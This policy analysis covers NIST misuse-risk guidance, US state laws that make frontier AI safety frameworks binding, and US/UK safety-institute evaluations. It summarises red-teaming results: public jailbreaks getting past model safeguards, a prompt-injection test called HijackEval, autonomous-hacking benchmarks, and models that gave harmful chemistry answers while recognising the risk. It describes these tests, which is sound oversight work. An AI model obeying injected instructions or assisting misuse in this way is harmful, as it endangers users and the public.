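NIST released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) in the same month as the final profile. The draft looks much more like a developer's safety framework than the profile does. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote it. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety.

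The draft concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, deception and obfuscation, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. It expressly leaves bias, discrimination and hallucination to other guidance, including the generative AI profile. Its coverage is close to the short list in the safety frameworks, except that it adds sexual images and omits harm that models cause when nobody is misusing them.

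The procedure begins before training, when the developer lists "threat profiles", each specifying a dangerous capability, a type of attacker and what the attacker might do with it. The developer then estimates how much the model would help compared with the tools that attacker already has, and predicts the new model's abilities from those of similar models. Next it sets a threshold for each profile, above which it considers the risk unacceptable. It tests the finished model and manages the risk before release.

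NIST did not propose a threshold for any of this. It advised developers to weigh benefits against risks when choosing one and to refine it as circumstances change, for example when expected benefits increase. A company could therefore accept more danger from a more useful model and still follow the guidance. In the draft, NIST also asks for risk thresholds, whereas the safety frameworks set capability thresholds.

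NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The corresponding practice no longer mentions thresholds. Instead, developers should match each capability they anticipate with suitable safeguards and show that these are adequate. Even without thresholds, this is closer to the developers' own approach, because safeguards now depend directly on what the model can do. NIST also added detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and removed deception and obfuscation from the opening list of examples.

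The institute's endnotes cite Anthropic's updated scaling policy, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4 and o1, Google DeepMind's work on testing for dangerous capabilities, the White House commitments and the G7 code. They also cite sceptical essays, including one arguing that OpenAI's CBRN tests "seem unclear" and another maintaining that safety is not a property of a model. The endnotes are stronger evidence of borrowing from developers than the twelve-risk profile offers, and they also show that NIST looked beyond the companies' view of their own tests.

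SIIA, a software trade association, also asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" if nobody yet knew how to carry them out, and objected that the first draft treated dual-use models as uniform. NIST acknowledged in a footnote to the second draft that current science may not allow developers to meet some objectives in full. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, but a lobbying organisation has an interest in appearing effective. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post updated in 2026, says that more than 70 experts gave feedback.

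NIST does not seem to have issued a final version of the guidance. It took comments until 15 March 2025, as it announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the consultation as closed. Werner described the project as still active in August 2025.

### Guidance on running benchmarks

NIST's more recent work covers how to test a model but not which dangers to test for. On 30 January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and mark. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and CAISI intends it for developers,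 companies that deploy models and outside evaluators.

CAISI drew partly on its experience of testing models with "leading U.S. AI organizations" and partly on NIST's measurement research. The companies' testing practice may therefore influence the instructions for testing their models. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March and warned that they might be subject to public disclosure, but it did not plan to publish them. That will make it harder for outsiders to see which changes came from developers.

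A related report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the statistics of benchmark scores. A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to include, so a small lead over another model may not reflect a real difference. NIST tested a type of regression that separates differences between models from differences between questions, using 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques did. According to the report's abstract, it also estimates how hard each question is. Evaluators can use these estimates to check benchmarks written by others, including AI developers.

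An international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement already refers evaluators to the draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The network's best-practice document, published in July (NAAIMES, 2026), leaves most questions about testing AI agents to other guidance. For those questions, it recommends the NIST draft and a protocol from METR, the non-profit that helped to design the first safety frameworks.

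NIST has also begun to control some test material itself. Its AITE programme, launched in 2026, tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents a developer from tuning its model to the questions, even if the developer influenced the guidance for running the tests. The first tests are for models that handle both images and text.

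## Company safety frameworks as legal duties, from Seoul to California, New York and Illinois

NIST advises developers to match their safeguards to what a model can do, but companies do not have to follow this advice. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework already risks a fine.

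These laws use the same idea as Anthropic's policy of September 2023, which came out less than three years before the third state law.

### From a British paper to a pledge in Seoul

The British government took up the idea in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit. Under the heading "responsible capability scaling", the paper advised developers to assess risks before training and release, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause. It created no duties and left developers to choose the thresholds.

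In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, taking advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.

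Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul pledge, though Google DeepMind's came only four days earlier. The pledge mattered more for other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists nine others that had kept the promise to publish a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. It also lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Companies that broke the pledge faced no penalty, except perhaps some damage to their reputation.

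### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have given the state much more power. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and made developers hire an outside auditor. If a model caused death or serious damage, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it targeted large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky ways.

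Newsom then commissioned a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

This borrowing is easy to trace. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators credit the major developers with having voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but complain that not all developers report consistently or fully enough.

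The harms in SB 53 follow the developers' categories less closely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things listed in the right-hand column below.

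| Harm | Developers' frameworks, 2023–24 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN at Anthropic and OpenAI; biology alone at Google DeepMind | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Hacking | Includes help for human attackers | Cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Autonomy, including self-replication | Evading the control of the developer or user |
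| Other crimes | None | Conduct without human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |
| Persuasion | OpenAI, until 2025 | None |
| Speeding up AI research | Google DeepMind | None |

California set its own thresholds, which are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2023 definition. Its monetary threshold is at least a hundred times lower, and the model only has to contribute materially to the harm, not cause it directly.

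The statute, however, covers less hacking than the frameworks do. Read literally, its definition excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, because humans are supervising the model. The omission is odd because the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Developers often make a similar comparison between a model and a search engine, but the exclusion probably came from the working group. It had told policymakers to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies, and gave search engines as its example.

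The law has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A "large frontier developer" also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. Smaller ones must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, covering such things as its release date and intended uses.

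That framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. Four of them are the core of the old company policies:

- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- its review of both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its criteria for updating the framework.

The rest are use of outside assessors, security of unreleased model weights, response to serious incidents, internal governance, risks from the company's own use of its models, and adoption of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

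Under California's SB 53, developers set their own thresholds. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose and requires them only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. State officials cannot reject a threshold as too high. The Department of Technology must review some definitions each year, but those definitions determine which companies the law covers, and the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

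A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can make changes without anyone's approval, including ones that weaken the framework. The statute also doesn't require developers to stop if safeguards fall short, which was the most demanding promise made in Seoul. A developer that has written such a promise into its framework must keep it until it edits the framework to remove it.

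The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework, as well as making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For a developer at the revenue threshold for "large", $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What the legislature cut, and for whom

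Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. The committee lists changes that Wiener accepted "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, who often do red-teaming, lost their whistleblower protection. Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

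Most of these cuts reduced developers' compliance costs or made the law harder for outsiders to use. The most telling example is the audits, which the committee noted matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. In cutting them, the legislature followed industry's wishes over the experts' advice.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on SB 53. In a letter of support, which the committee quotes, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

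Neither OpenAI nor Google appears on the list of supporters or opponents. The industry's objections came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. In a joint letter, these three called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted companies to be able to withhold confidential information without justifying each redaction.

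Their main objection was that the law's requirements depend on a developer's size, although small companies can also build dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the working group had when it made the same point. The criticism is fair, though an association of large companies has an obvious interest in making it.

Anthropic may have supported SB 53 because it sincerely wanted a legal minimum, because the law would bind its rivals while requiring little change from Anthropic, or both. The letter doesn't show which reason mattered more, but it does show that at least one developer saw SB 53 as its own practice written into law.

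### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. The original was stricter in some respects. An earlier New York State Senate text required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developers had followed them. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

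Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with text taken largely from California's law. Legislators also copied California's finding about industry best practice, changing a few words. The amendments removed the test of whether a third party could check compliance, even though Hochul had wanted the law to be more specific.

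The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and the same ten matters for the framework. The two framework duties differ slightly in wording, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each matter, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A court might interpret the two duties differently.

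New York's more important additions concern supervision. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, and lets the department make rules. Large developers must file a statement with the office, including the names of their main owners, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for its quarterly reports on internal risks, but in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. These powers are modest, though officials could use the rulemaking power to ask for more than the statute does.

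Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act borrows many of its core obligations from the California and New York laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
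| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

California and New York also require faster notice, within 24 hours, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

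Illinois stands apart by requiring large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

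Safety frameworks have become legal duties, but developers still write the frameworks they must follow. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. In a compliance audit, the auditor can check whether the company ran its tests and applied the safeguards, but does not have to consider whether it should have acted much earlier, when the model could guide a novice through half the steps. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by having a state board set the auditing standards.

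California legislators returned to auditors in two bills introduced in 2025. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models under safety plans that those organisations had drawn up. Private certifiers, rather than developers, would therefore have set the standard. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which concerns who may audit more than the standards they apply.

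Most developers covered by one of the three state laws will be covered by all of them, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a de facto national compliance standard". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that jurisdictions worldwide are converging on such frameworks, which the EU's code of practice also requires, and recommends that China mandate them too. It describes jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions". That overstates the independence of the American states, at least, because New York and Illinois adapted a Californian text whose drafters openly credited the companies.

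### What the frameworks commit companies to

If the law holds developers to their own frameworks, the content of those frameworks matters a great deal. Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

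Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its peers.

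| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Nearly all the companies share some gaps. None commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, so a danger outside the usual short list could go unnoticed. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate, and many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For models that escape control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Several judge their risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

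The percentages are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. The researchers scored only the frameworks, so a company with excellent unpublished practices would score badly, and one with well-defined but reckless thresholds could score well. Ratings also vary with the method. Meta scored 21% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at more than frameworks, gave it 5%.

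For a lawyer, the exact scores matter less than the wording. Most companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", which makes these commitments hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a breach under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

### Enforceable promises or private law?

On a sympathetic reading, these statutes turn public relations into legal obligations. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's properties and tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A large developer that did this in California today could be liable both for failing to publish the required report and for breaching its own framework. Employees who assess safety risks also have legal protection if they report violations to the Attorney General. The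 Seoul commitments created neither the liability nor the protection.

A critic could say that the developer's own standard has become the legal one, and that the state has agreed to enforce it whatever it says. xAI is another example. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. By then, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's limits on cyber evaluations. If the draft had been a binding framework under SB 53, xAI could still have loosened its thresholds, as long as it published the change and a reason for it within 30 days.

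Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its scaling policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic may only have wanted a clear document for regulators. But if other companies do the same, the penalty for non-compliance may apply to the less comprehensive document, leaving the other covered only by the ban on false statements.

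Each reading is right about part of the law. The legislatures decided which harms count and how large they must be, and a developer can't change that by revising its published framework. But developers still decide how capable a model must become before they act, and they choose the tests.

Leaving thresholds to the companies is defensible because nobody has shown where the right ones lie, and one fixed by statute in 2025 might have been badly wrong. Even the best provisions from all twelve companies, combined, scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks.

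That reason does not apply to governance, where the best provisions combined scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Other dangerous industries commonly have internal auditors and senior risk officers, and AI companies could appoint them without a breakthrough in AI testing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Yet California and New York only require a developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices", and let the developer decide what those practices are.

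## What government safety institutes test, and with whose tests

California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their own tests. The British and American governments run safety institutes that test models directly, so a public body can, in principle, write its own tests and score the results. Its independence in practice depends on who wrote the tests and who decides which models it can access.

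Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts British funding at £100 million until 2030 and American funding at $10 million for 2024–25. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did nearly all the work described here under its two earlier names.

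### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The safeguard tests used "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the same areas except safeguards.

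| Domain | US institute's tests | UK institute's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions, which for o1 came from LAB-Bench, by the non-profit FutureHouse | Unpublished |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges; for o1, Cybench, which Stanford researchers compiled from competitions | 32 private tasks and 15 from a public competition |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in which the model improves another model; for o1, MLAgentBench, also from Stanford | Private tasks, including software engineering and general reasoning |
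| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

The domains the institutes tested are close to the developers' own. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the company tested the same Claude model for risks in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. Neither joint report covers persuasion, which OpenAI still tracked at the time, or chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. By February 2025, however, UK AISI listed chemical misuse among the risks it assessed.

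Testing for software and AI development is better evidence of borrowing than testing for biological threats or hacking, which governments knew about without developers' help. The institutes explained that a model unable to finish a task alone might still help make other software more capable. Six months earlier, Google DeepMind had made machine learning research one of its four safety categories.

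No frontier developer wrote any of the public tests named in the o1 report. The UK institute had in-house and outside specialists write its private hacking tasks.

The UK institute also had its own difficulty scale, on which expert reviewers rated each hacking task by the skill a person would need to solve it, from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced nation state). Level 1 is a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years in the profession. This scale is the closest thing in either report to a government's own capability threshold, but the institute didn't attach any consequence to reaching a level. Only two of the tasks were at level 4 and none was higher. The institute also left some of its nine skill areas untested, including social engineering.

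The same models ranked differently on the two institutes' hacking tests. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, and the best of the other models solved 35%. On the UK tasks for technical non-experts, o1 solved 79% by the same measure and the upgraded Claude solved 90%, though that difference is within the margin of error. A company allowed to choose between these tests could have picked the one with the result it preferred.

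Anthropic's 2023 policy also counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Researchers already used similar measures for models that write code, so the match is weak evidence that government testers borrowed the measure from Anthropic.

Both institutes published some findings that were awkward for Anthropic. The US institute got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute found that it could do so routinely. They added that other companies' models had shown the same weakness, and that companies and countries differ over which requests are harmful.

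Neither report could have stopped a release. In the o1 report, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had measured only some of its abilities, and judging its risk would take much more.

In a smaller exercise that autumn, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI ran three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had published two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMMLU (multilingual questions). The institutes knew that models already scored near the maximum on GSM8K, but they mainly wanted to practise testing together.

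### Who wrote CAISI's benchmarks

CAISI's published work then turned to Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek, after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

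Shorter evaluations followed. CAISI published one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, and CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and, jointly with UK AISI, a report on another Moonshot model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The next table sorts the capability benchmarks in these four evaluations by author.

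| Model tested | AI developer | University researchers | Independent evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified, MMMLU | Cybench, CVE-Bench, MMLU-Pro, GPQA | None | SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified, FrontierScience | GPQA | ARC-AGI-2 | CTF-Archive, PortBench, SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified, FrontierScience | ExploitBench, GPQA | None | CTF-Archive, PortBench, SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 |
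| Kimi K3 | None | ExploitBench | None | The Last Ones |

There are 15 different benchmarks here. Government institutes wrote six, university researchers five, OpenAI three and the ARC Prize Foundation one.

OpenAI's three tests measure general ability. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes bugs in real software, FrontierScience uses questions in the style of science olympiads, and MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. None measures whether a model can help with a weapon, break into a computer or escape control. All the hacking tests came from universities or the institutes. So any influence developers had on how governments measure danger did not come from writing the tests in these reports.

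OpenAI's tests also show little sign of favouring its own models. In the GLM-5.2 report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified, behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 90% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 87%. It trailed the same two models on FrontierScience, though Opus 4.8 beat it by only half a point.

Some of the six can only loosely be called government tests, because CAISI took their questions from elsewhere. The questions in its three mathematics sets come from student competitions, and those in CTF-Archive come from a hacking course platform at Arizona State University. PortBench is more clearly CAISI's own. A model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version does the same job. CAISI has not released PortBench, so developers cannot train on its questions.

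CAISI's use of private tests affected its verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Benchmark | Author | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 74% | 79% |
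| GPQA | New York University researchers | 90% | 91% |
| Three mathematics sets | CAISI, from competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| CTF-Archive | CAISI, from a university platform | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench | CAISI | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek matched Claude on the science questions and did slightly better in mathematics, but it did much worse in hacking, rewriting programs and solving ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles. CAISI kept PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation had shown its puzzles to only a few outsiders, so DeepSeek may have done worse on them because it had no chance to prepare. Or it may be weaker at those kinds of work, since it also did badly on the public CTF-Archive.

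CAISI also affected the result by giving each of five domains equal weight. DeepSeek's abstract reasoning score came from ARC-AGI-2 alone and its mathematics score from three benchmarks, so its poor ARC-AGI-2 result counted as much as its three good mathematics results combined.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The article added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the tests after seeing DeepSeek fail them. But that does not show that the set was fair, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to check.

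Institutes also have to choose how to run a borrowed test. CAISI tends to report lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other evaluators do, which it attributes to differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. It rebuilt ExploitBench, a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University, to run on Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. But when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

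### Political choices about what to test

CAISI went well beyond the developers' categories in one respect, by testing whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which no American safety framework covers. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but 7% in English.

This is hard to explain as a concession to developers' ideas about safety, though it helps American developers commercially. In NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The evaluation did find serious weaknesses. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But CAISI's tasks include both measuring and securing American leadership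 in AI, and Lutnick's comments mixed the two.

By autumn 2026 the White House was becoming more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre, and the three who were moving would report to them.

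So American politicians seem to have chosen the subjects of the published evaluations at least as much as developers have. The measurements may still be good, but political influence over the subjects is a different problem from capture by developers.

### Tests the institutes built

The Last Ones, from the UK institute, is a simulated company network that a model has to attack. The full attack has 32 steps, crosses four parts of the network and involves about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete the rest of the attack by itself, so the test measures sustained hacking, while a competition challenge usually requires only one technique.

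In the July 2026 report, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the American models best at hacking averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four commercially released models with private weights had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone pointed it at them and gave it a way in. They also noted that nobody defends the simulated network, that the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and that the builders deliberately left a route through. This makes the simulation a poor test of OpenAI's original "high" threshold, which concerned well-defended targets. A test designed for that threshold would have used a harder network. The institute that built this one seems to have wanted to measure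 how much of a complete attack a model can carry out alone.

ExploitBench supplied evidence about a narrower skill. It gives a model known faults in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores how far the model gets towards taking over the machine. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models managed it on an average of 20.

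CAISI has also built tests of security and safeguards. In HijackEval, a model works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and an attacker's instructions are hidden among the files. The test checks whether the model follows them. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack in the test, but some attacks that CAISI's own software had tailored to it succeeded.

To test for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests and a private set of sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests, but it never refused to help with ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. Anyone judging the model's safety by the 30 requests alone would have missed this. The developers' frameworks define how dangerous a model's abilities may become but give much less guidance on detecting this kind of gap, so this part of the testing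 was CAISI's own addition.

Government institutes do not always write all of their own test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, which builds testing systems for public and private customers, developed it with the institute. According to Scale, the government chose chemistry. Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half of the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. Models often recognised that an answer might be misused and gave it anyway.

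Here the institute chose the danger and a contractor helped to write the test. This division of labour is sensible if the institute can check the work, and the two can keep the questions from developers. But the contractor may also want business from private customers, so the institute still needs staff who can judge the quality of chemistry questions. The institute is also developing the method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user.

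### Access on the developers' terms

An institute with excellent tests still needs a model to run them on. For an unreleased American model, it has to ask the developer.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what a model could do. Experts from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

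If the developer agrees, CAISI can test a model with its safeguards off, which is access an outsider would find very hard to get. This avoids some guesswork, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still know the answer, and testers can't tell from the refusal. Developers face the same difficulty in their own tests. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes, in effect assuming that the model could have done the task.

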